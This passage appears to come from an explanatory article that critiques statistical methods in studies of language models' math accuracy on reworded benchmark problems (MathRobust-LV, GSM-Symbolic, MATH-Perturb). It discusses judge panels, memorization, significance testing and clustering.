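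Another problem appears in one of the paper's own examples, a 1938 question that offers a choice between a proof about determinants and a problem about a quadratic polynomial. o3 chose the polynomial and solved it. The rewrite drops the polynomial option, makes the determinants larger and asks for several further results. o3 failed the rewrite, but this isn't evidence that it failed to transfer its plan, because it had never used the determinant plan.

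The experiment with partial solutions is also inconclusive. When four models retried kernel rewrites they had failed, they solved 15.8% without help and 23.3% with the opening of an expert solution, a difference that chance could explain. If the models had failed only because they couldn't find the plan, the opening should have helped more. The weak effect would also make sense if they could find roughly the right approach but couldn't carry it out.

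### Five judges from one model

The kernel rewrites have new answers, so researchers can't copy the old ones from the seeds and have to check that each new problem, proof and answer fit together. Hao and colleagues used a panel of five judges, each a separate call to o3. The judges see the seed, its solution, the plan, the rewritten problem and its new proof. If any judge objects, o3 repairs the rewrite and the panel checks it again. A rewrite passes if all five judges accept it in two consecutive rounds, within a limit of 15 rounds. The panel sent back 64 of the 1,051 rewrites at least once, and all of them eventually passed.

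The paper calculates that a flawed rewrite has less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of passing. It assumes that a single judge wrongly accepts a flawed rewrite 4% of the time. To pass, the rewrite has to fool ten judges in a row, five in each of two rounds, and 15 rounds contain 14 such pairs of consecutive rounds. The probability is therefore at most

14 × 0.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹³.

Multiplying the probabilities this way requires the judges' errors to be independent, which five calls to the same model don't guarantee. The calls share the same training and instructions, so an error missed in one call is likely to be missed in the others. Suppose that 1% of flawed rewrites contain an error that o3 never detects. These will pass however many times o3 checks them, so the chance of a flawed rewrite passing is at least 1 in 100, which is 100 million times the paper's limit. The repairs could increase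 this chance, since o3 revises each rewrite until o3 itself accepts it.

The 4% figure is also the wrong error rate for the calculation, which requires the rate at which a judge accepts bad rewrites. The researchers checked 25 rejected rewrites and found one wrong decision, meaning that the panel had rejected a good rewrite. To estimate how often judges accept bad ones, the researchers could insert known mistakes into rewrites and count how many the judges miss. The paper acknowledges that its judges all come from one model family. Using judges from several companies, or a program that checks the proofs formally, would make shared errors less likely.

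The rewrites may still be good. People checked about 105 of the accepted rewrites, a random tenth, and found no serious errors. If they checked carefully, the true error rate is probably below 3%. Errors at that rate would explain at most about 2 of the 14.9 points that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost. This small human check is much better evidence than the calculation.

### Irrelevant clauses

Adding an irrelevant clause tests whether a model can tell which facts it needs to solve a problem. In the best-known example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

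Accuracy on such problems fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause generally didn't restore the lost accuracy. The researchers conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding what the statements mean.

But people normally mention a fact because it matters, so a solver may reasonably try to use it. In the baker's problem, the four burnt rolls are irrelevant if they end up in the bags or among the 12 left over. If the baker throws them away first, then 36 − 4x = 12 and x = 6. A model that answers 6 may have understood the sentence but made a different assumption. One of Apple's problems has a similar weakness. The solver must find how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the intended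 answer, but the word "if" makes it look like a condition.

A replication in 2026 tested how much such ambiguity matters. Apple had not released its problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause meant to be irrelevant for each of 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. One of the rejected clauses stated that officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers, which would change the score. On the unfiltered problems, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's test. On the 117 that passed the filter, it fell by at most 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a drop that could be due to chance. GPT-4o had lost almost 32 points in Apple's 2024 test, so better models can't fully explain the smaller drop.

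The filter is likely to remove clauses that mislead language models, because it relies on a language model, which is likely to label those same clauses relevant. The 117 remaining clauses may therefore be the ones least likely to mislead models. A strict filter might remove the kiwi problem, for example, even though most people would still count a small kiwi as a kiwi. Giving the unfiltered problems to people would show which clauses are really ambiguous.

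Results from *MGSM-Pro* also suggest that irrelevant information does little harm when it is clearly separate from the question. For example, a problem about Janet selling eggs gains a sentence about her uncle bringing her 41 apples every week. In English, with new names in both versions, adding such a sentence lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by only 0.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.7. The largest drop among the 12 models was 6.1 points, for GPT-OSS 20B.

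### Recalling the old answer or doing new arithmetic

Suppose a model has memorized that the answer to the baker's problem is 7. If the baker becomes a librarian with 40 books, 4 shelves and 12 books left, the calculation is still (40 − 12)/4, so harder arithmetic can't explain a wrong answer. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the model did the calculation, because it may have matched the numbers to the original problem and repeated the memorized answer.

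If the baker instead has 437 rolls, 19 bags and 38 rolls left over, the answer is (437 − 38)/19 = 21, so remembering the original answer, 7, doesn't help. But a model that gets this version wrong may have made a mistake dividing 399 by 19, even though it would have solved the original problem without relying on memory.

Memorized answers therefore affect the two tests in opposite ways. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 seeds, 70 by working them out and 10 from memory. If it still recognizes the reworded problems, it solves 80 of those too, so its score doesn't drop. With new numbers it solves at most 70. If harder arithmetic makes it miss another 3, its score drops by 13 points, and the total doesn't show how much of that is due to memorization. A model that memorized many answers may therefore show only a small drop after rewording, and one that memorized very few may still show a large drop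 when the numbers change.

Choosing the new numbers carefully reduces this problem. With 44 rolls instead of 40, the answer changes to 8, and dividing 32 by 4 is about as easy as dividing 28 by 4. Researchers can also look at the wrong answers. An answer of 7 to the problem with 437 rolls is probably the seed problem's answer recalled from memory, while 20 or 22 is probably a calculation error.

An even better check is to compare problems the model is likely to have seen in training with problems it is less likely to have seen. *MATH-Perturb* allows this because 164 of its seed problems come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. On the simple versions, the 18 models lost an average of 4.2 points on the training problems and only 0.1 on the test problems, whereas harder arithmetic should lower accuracy on both.

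MetaMath-13B, an older model specialized in mathematics, is the clearest case. It solved 32.3% of the training seeds but only 7.3% of their simple versions. On the test problems, it solved 5.2% of the seeds and 7.8% of the simple versions. Most of its success on the training seeds apparently depended on having been trained on them.

Changing the numbers does not reveal every kind of memorization. A model that has learned to subtract the leftover rolls and divide by the number of bags will solve the problem with 44 rolls without working out why the method works, and will solve the one with 437 if its arithmetic is good enough. Changing the problem's structure can expose this reliance on a memorized method. If the baker fills x bags with x rolls each and has 4 left, then x² = 36 and x = 6, but a model that still divides by the seed's 4 bags gets 36 ÷ 4 = 9.

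## Whether a fall in accuracy shows dependence on wording

When most models did worse on reworded problems with the same mathematics, Kirtane and colleagues took it as a sign that models rely on surface features. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Each variant has the same correct answer and solution logic as its seed.
2. Each variant is as difficult as its seed.
3. The model's accuracy is lower on the variants by more than chance would produce.
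4. Nothing except the wording explains the difference.

If all four are true, the model's success depends on wording.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues go further and conclude that the models "are not performing formal reasoning". Kirtane and colleagues are more cautious, writing that benchmark scores alone can't establish genuine mathematical reasoning and claiming no definitive insight into the models' internal workings. Drawing a conclusion about reasoning from dependence on wording requires a separate premise, so that premise comes after the other four.

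A fall in accuracy after rewording indicates that a model depends on wording, but a model can also depend heavily on wording without any drop in its average score. Paraphrasing sharply changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate on many individual GSM8K problems, for example, but the rises and falls largely cancelled out.

### Same answer, same difficulty

Broken variants, for which the answer copied from the original problem is wrong, are the main threat to the premise that rewording preserves the answer. They can also inflate a model's rank. *FormInv* audited MathCheck, a published benchmark that includes reworded problems, and found wrong paraphrases in 4 of 129 groups. Without them, GPT-4o fell from second place to last among four models, because it had given the expected answers to broken problems on which the others were marked wrong.

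Finding such errors takes fairly little work. *FormInv* flags a paraphrase when about two-thirds of the models solve the original but miss the new version. In a trial with planted errors, it caught all eight that changed the correct answer and flagged no sound paraphrases. It missed one error that left the correct answer the same. Kirtane and colleagues already have answers from 34 models, so they could run this check on their 520 variants without new tests. Someone would still have to read the flagged texts, since most models may also miss a variant that is sound but hard.

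It is less clear what it means for the variants to be as difficult as the originals. If a problem's difficulty is how often a solver gets it wrong, then any real drop in accuracy shows that the variants were harder for that model, which contradicts the premise of equal difficulty. The premise makes sense only if difficulty is measured independently of the tested model, such as by how well people do. But people can find puzzles with the same structure very unequal in difficulty, as the experiments with the Tower of Hanoi show. A drop might then mean only that the variants are harder for everyone.

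A defender can answer that changing dogs to books is a much milder change, and that careless rewriting should make problems easier about as often as harder, so the differences would mostly average out over 520 variants. But rewriting may make problems harder more often than easier, because contest problems have usually been through several rounds of editing and a quick rewrite is perhaps more likely to lose clarity than to gain it. Nobody has given the seeds and variants of *MathRobust-LV* to people under the same conditions, so it is still an assumption that they are equally difficult.

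### Whether chance could produce the drop

A model's score on 130 problems is an estimate of how it would do on problems of that kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that.

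Kirtane and colleagues report no margins, but their accuracies are enough for a rough calculation. Qwen3-4B solved 82.28% of the 130 seeds and 77.12% of the 520 variants. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the drop would be

√(0.8228 × 0.1772/130 + 0.7712 × 0.2288/520) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. The 95% margin is then about 7.5 points, which is larger than the drop of 5.17. The data would fit anything from a gain of 2 points to a drop of nearly 13.

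OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B had the largest drop in the paper, 11.52 points with a standard error of 4.3, which gives z ≈ 2.7. If there were no real effect, a z at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. But with 34 models tested, a large drop in at least one of them is more likely to occur by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold here becomes 0.15%, which requires a z of about 3.2, so even the largest drop is not statistically significant after the correction.

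On the same assumptions, only one other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, passes even the uncorrected threshold, with a z of 2.0. Chance alone would produce about two such results out of 34. GPT-5's drop of 0.77 points equals one of the 130 seed problems, so the drop would have been zero if GPT-5 had missed one more of them.

### How pairing and clustering change the margin

These answers are not independent, however, because each variant has the same mathematics as its seed, and a model that solves one will often solve the other. Part of the uncertainty in a score comes from whether the sample happens to contain easy or hard problems. An easy seed raises both scores, so comparing each seed with its own variants largely cancels this part of the uncertainty and narrows the margin of error.

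The four variants of a seed also resemble each other, which widens the margin. If a model always solved all four or none, 520 variants would contain no more information than 130. Statisticians call such groups clusters, and Miller found that accounting for clustering nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, a benchmark of 250 problems, each in ten languages, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it tripled the standard error.

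Both effects depend on the correlation r between a model's results on two versions of a problem. It is 0 if success on one version says nothing about the other, and close to 1 if the results nearly always agree. Let s be the accuracy on the seeds and v the accuracy on the variants. If r is the same for every pair of versions, the squared standard error of the drop is

[s(1 − s) + v(1 − v)(1 + 3r)/4 − 2r√(s(1 − s)v(1 − v))]/130.

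The factor (1 + 3r)/4 comes from clustering and the last term from pairing. The table shows how much r matters.

| Correlation r | Qwen3-4B: margin with clustering only | Qwen3-4B: margin with clustering and pairing | OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B: z with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.8 |

Kirtane and colleagues don't report r, but other data give a rough idea of it. Miller's figures for MGSM imply a correlation of about 0.3 between translations of the same problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B ten times on each of three small contest sets, and the variation they found implies a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 between two runs on the same text. For reworded English problems, an r between 0.3 and 0.6 seems plausible.

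OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B's drop would then probably still be significant after the correction for 34 models. Qwen3-4B's drop would be significant, even without that correction, only if r were at least slightly above 0.5. The team could settle this with the answers it already has. For each seed, it would take the seed's own result (1 or 0), subtract the share of the four variants solved, and then calculate the standard error of the 130 differences. This accounts for both pairing and clustering.

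### McNemar's test

When each seed has only one variant, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong results is McNemar's. It compares the number of problems a model solved only in the original wording (losses) with the number it solved only after rewording (gains). *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains that pairs with the same result in both wordings do not affect the test. If rewording has no effect, each changed result is equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

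Suppose again that a model solves 80 of 100 seeds and 76 of their variants. Accuracy drops by 4 points in every row of this table, but the rows differ in how many results change.

| Lost | Gained | Unchanged | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 96 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84 | 45% |
| 24 | 20 | 56 | 65% |

None of these is significant at the 5% level. Six losses and no gains would be significant, because six coin tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time. For larger numbers, a good approximate test uses the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c), where b is the number of losses and c is the number of gains. This statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. With 10 losses and 6 gains, the statistic is 16/16 = 1.

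The test can also be applied to the Somali version of GSM8K by Karim and colleagues, which has one variant per seed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 24 problems and gained 14, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 41 and gained 8, which would occur by chance about twice in a million. So for some models, the fall in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test doesn't show whether the losses came from the new cultural context, the extra spaces or a few ambiguous variants.

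McNemar's test is misleading when several pairs come from one seed. In Kutakh's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, the ambiguous problem about cannolis caused about half of the net loss when the model wrote programs. Counting those losses as separate pieces of evidence would greatly overstate how general the drop is. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study with the same kind of data, instead resamples whole seeds with replacement 20,000 times, so that repeats of one seed stay together, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of these results gives the margin of error.

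### Why 28 falls are not 28 findings

Accuracy fell for 28 of the 34 models in *MathRobust-LV*. If each model's change were an independent coin toss, 28 or more falls would happen about once in 10,000 tries. This seems to be much stronger evidence than a drop in any single model.

But all 34 models answered the same texts. If ten of the variants happened to be confusing, most of the models would lose points on those ten, and dozens of the falls in accuracy would have the same cause. Many of the models are also closely related. Thirteen have "Qwen" in their names, and DeepScaleR-1.5B is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. When only the model with the best seed score from each of the eight main developers is counted, six fell and two rose. If each model were independently as likely to rise as to fall, at least six of the eight would fall 14% of the time.

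A better test would average all the models' results on each seed and on its variants, then check whether the 130 differences between these averages are reliably above zero. That would treat the problems, not the models, as the sample, so it would show whether the drop is likely to appear with other problems.

### Two re-analyses of GSM-Symbolic

Apple's GSM-Symbolic has been scrutinized in this way twice. It changes the numbers in its questions, so it isn't a pure test of wording, but it has the same statistical problems as tests that change only the wording.

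*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) used the published totals to compare each model's results on the 100 seed problems with its results on the variants. It applied Fisher's exact test, which treats all answers as independent. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant change.

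Two of those four results may be mistakes in the original data. Apple's published variant scores are identical for Gemma-7b and its chat version, including the standard deviation, as they are for Llama-3-8B and its chat version, even though the seed scores in each pair differ widely. Someone seems to have copied a number into the wrong row, which would explain Gemma-7b's apparent drop of 24 points and Llama-3-8B's apparent gain of 14. In a later rerun, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points and Llama-3-8B lost 7.6.

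The post also tested the models as a group, keeping one from each of seven families to limit the problem of related models. Chance would produce a pattern at least this uneven 4.7% of the time with the largest model from each family, and 7.8% of the time with the smallest. The post calls this weak evidence of a real drop, which seems fair.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) did the rerun in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, testing 20 of the open models again. Because they had every individual answer, they could use a mixed model, which estimates a separate baseline difficulty for each seed along with the effect of being a variant. They found the margins of error by refitting the model 2,000 times on random samples of whole templates, which kept questions from the same template together.

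Accuracy changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, and it fell for all eight. After a correction for testing 20 models, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant. Other drops may also be real, since accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, often by 5 to 8 points, and 100 seeds are too few to reliably distinguish drops of that size from chance. But the 19 falls aren't 19 independent confirmations, because all the models were tested on the same seeds.

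### Larger numbers and different failures

Długosz and colleagues also found that GSM-Symbolic contains larger numbers than the original problems, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged the difference insignificant. They scored each text by adding up the base-ten logarithms of its whole numbers. A problem with 40, 4 and 12 scores about 3.3, while one with 437, 19 and 38 scores about 5.5. For four of the eight models, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for this score.

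That is weaker than it sounds, because a small change can move a result across the 5% significance threshold. For gemma-2b, the odds of a correct answer on a variant were 0.42 times those on the original before the adjustment and 0.49 times after it, so larger numbers explain little of that drop. They explain more of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini, where the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59.

The ICLR Blogposts analysis also suggests that larger numbers may explain part of a fall in accuracy. In one seed problem, a boy has 62 toys, but Apple's template for it allows only totals between 100 and 500. From tests of plain addition, the post estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is about three-quarters as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though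 it comes from one template out of 100. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same comparison gives a difference of less than 1 point.

To find out what lay behind the drops, Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models four other prompt formats. Two used ordinary language, one of which asked the model to list the given quantities before solving. The other two asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran. The results differed from model to model:

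| Model | What happened with other prompts | Explanation by Długosz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | The drop persisted in ordinary language and disappeared with programs | Weak arithmetic |
| gemma-2b | The drop disappeared when the model first listed the quantities | Trouble keeping numbers attached to objects |
| gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B | The drop was significant only with the original prompt | Patterns learnt from training data |
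| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy collapsed in ordinary language, with many blank answers | Trouble following a format while solving |

The case of phi-2 is convincing, since its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6% when it wrote simple programs. For gemma-2b, the drop disappeared mainly because the model got worse at the seeds, which makes that case unconvincing. Compared with the other ordinary-language prompt, listing the quantities lowered its seed score from 21% to 12% and raised its variant score only from 10.9% to 14.5%. Długosz and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses and tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters, but similar drops can clearly have different causes.

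### Run-to-run variation

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, the variation between a model's runs on the same questions, from data noise, the uncertainty from having chosen one set of questions rather than another. Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces only prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons between models, so repetition helps a lot.

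HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is a useful comparison because it is about as large as the seed set in *MathRobust-LV*. With a single run per model and no pairing, the smallest difference between two models that can be detected on HumanEval is about 11 points. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

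Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. In their tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 28.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation was 0.3 points, though from just three runs. Scores on AIME 2024 could also differ by 6 to 8 points between computing clusters for the same model with the same settings, so seeds and variants should run on the same machines.

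Setting a model to always choose its most likely next word hides most of this variation, but Miller advises against it. If a model has a 60% chance of solving one problem and a 40% chance of solving another, with this setting it may always solve the first and always miss the second, so a difference of 20 percentage points appears as one of 100.

*FormInv* offers the best evidence that some flips are more than noise. The models in this study judge whether a mathematical statement is true. For theorems that a model judged correctly in their original form, the researchers sampled eight answers to each rewording and called a flip systematic if at most two were right. For Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one rewording caused a flip on 37.5% of these theorems and a systematic flip on 35.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 12.8% and 10.6%. Randomness therefore explains very few of these flips.

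However, the models without a reasoning mode had only 20 tokens for each answer, too few to work anything out. A theorem also counted as flipped if any of about six rewordings caused a failure. The result shows that wording can reliably change a model's quick verdict on a theorem it seems to know. A model that writes out a long solution to a word problem may behave differently, and its results may vary more between runs.

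### Whether anything else explains the drop

A drop in accuracy that is clearly larger than chance may still have a cause other than wording. If the variants keep the original numbers, harder arithmetic can't explain the drop, but other explanations remain possible, such as a token limit that cuts off more answers to the variants than to the originals.

Memorization is the hardest of these to interpret. A model that has memorized a seed's solution and fails on the variant depends on wording in one sense, because the familiar text helped it. But it may handle all unfamiliar wordings equally well. In that case, a teacher writing new exam questions would not need to worry about which phrasing to use, and the drop would show only that the seed score was too high. Kirtane and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that unfamiliar texts make it hard to separate robustness to language from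 the ability to generalize.

Their benchmark could help show whether memory or wording explains the fall in accuracy. All four variants of a seed are new texts, so a model is unlikely to have memorized any word for word. If it consistently solves two and misses the other two, exact memory of the seed doesn't explain the difference, but wording might. If it does equally well on all four but worse than on the seed, memory becomes a much better explanation. This comparison needs repeated runs and results for each variant, and the paper reports neither.

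Even if the wording is responsible, a drop in *MathRobust-LV* can't show whether the story, the sentences or the letter matters.

### From wording to reasoning

A fall in accuracy after rewording doesn't by itself show that a model doesn't reason. That would follow only if anything that reasons about a problem did equally well in every wording, and people don't. They can misread a long sentence, lose track of who gave what to whom, or assume that a ratio stays as it is now, and we don't conclude from such mistakes that they can't reason.

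Whether a drop in accuracy caused by rewording shows a failure of reasoning depends on what "reasoning" means. A defender of the premise could argue that it is about formal reasoning, in which a solver first reduces the text to equations and then works only with those. Once the problem has become 40 − 4x = 12, the baker and the librarian no longer matter. But a solver can misread the text and then reason perfectly from the wrong equation. The ICLR Blogposts analysis similarly divides the task into translating the text into operations and carrying them out, and counts only the translation as reasoning. By that definition, an error caused by wording is a failure of reasoning and an arithmetic slip is not. If reasoning starts from the equation, the reverse is true.

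Accuracy on the variants is often more informative than the size of the drop. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on the MATH test set solved almost no reworded problems, so they had little skill beyond memorization. But OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, despite its large drop, solved 64% of the variants in *MathRobust-LV*, and GPT-5 solved 97%. Exact recall of the seed problems is unlikely to explain so many correct answers to problems with new wording.

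A drop in accuracy after rewording is evidence about how reliable a model is across wordings. It doesn't show whether the model reasons when it succeeds, and neither does a high score on variants, since a memorized method may be enough to solve them. Testing for reasoning requires other methods, such as changing a problem so that the familiar method fails, or examining what happens inside the model.

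### Controls for each premise

Most of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect.

| Premise | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer and logic | Someone solves each variant without seeing the copied answer, then compares the steps with the seed's | The answers and steps match |
| Same difficulty | People solve seeds and variants under the same time limit, with no one seeing two versions of a problem | Similar accuracy and times |
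| More than chance | The model answers every unchanged seed and every variant at least ten times, and the test treats each seed with its variants as one cluster | The drop is clearly larger than the difference between two sets of runs on the seeds |
| Nothing except wording | The model answers all four families on the same new, unpublished seeds, with a high token limit | The drop persists, and one kind of change accounts for it |

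Comparing two sets of runs on the unchanged seeds is especially useful because the true difference is zero, so if a study's method finds a drop, something is wrong with the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, which it calls a null test. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can handle paired and clustered results and correct for testing many models. For one seed in several wordings, *FormInv* proposes Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two versions.

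Having the model answer each text several times can also replace a much larger benchmark. Suppose a model has Qwen3-4B's accuracies and a correlation of 0.5 between versions of a problem. If it answered each text once, researchers would need about 1,200 seeds with four variants each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 2.5 points, the average in *MathRobust-LV*. If it answered each text ten times, the existing 130 seeds would be enough. Both designs require roughly 6,000 answers, but the second needs no new problems. The calculation assumes that rewording affects all problems about equally. If rewording greatly lowers accuracy on a few problems and doesn't affect the rest, more runs won't make up for having too few seeds.
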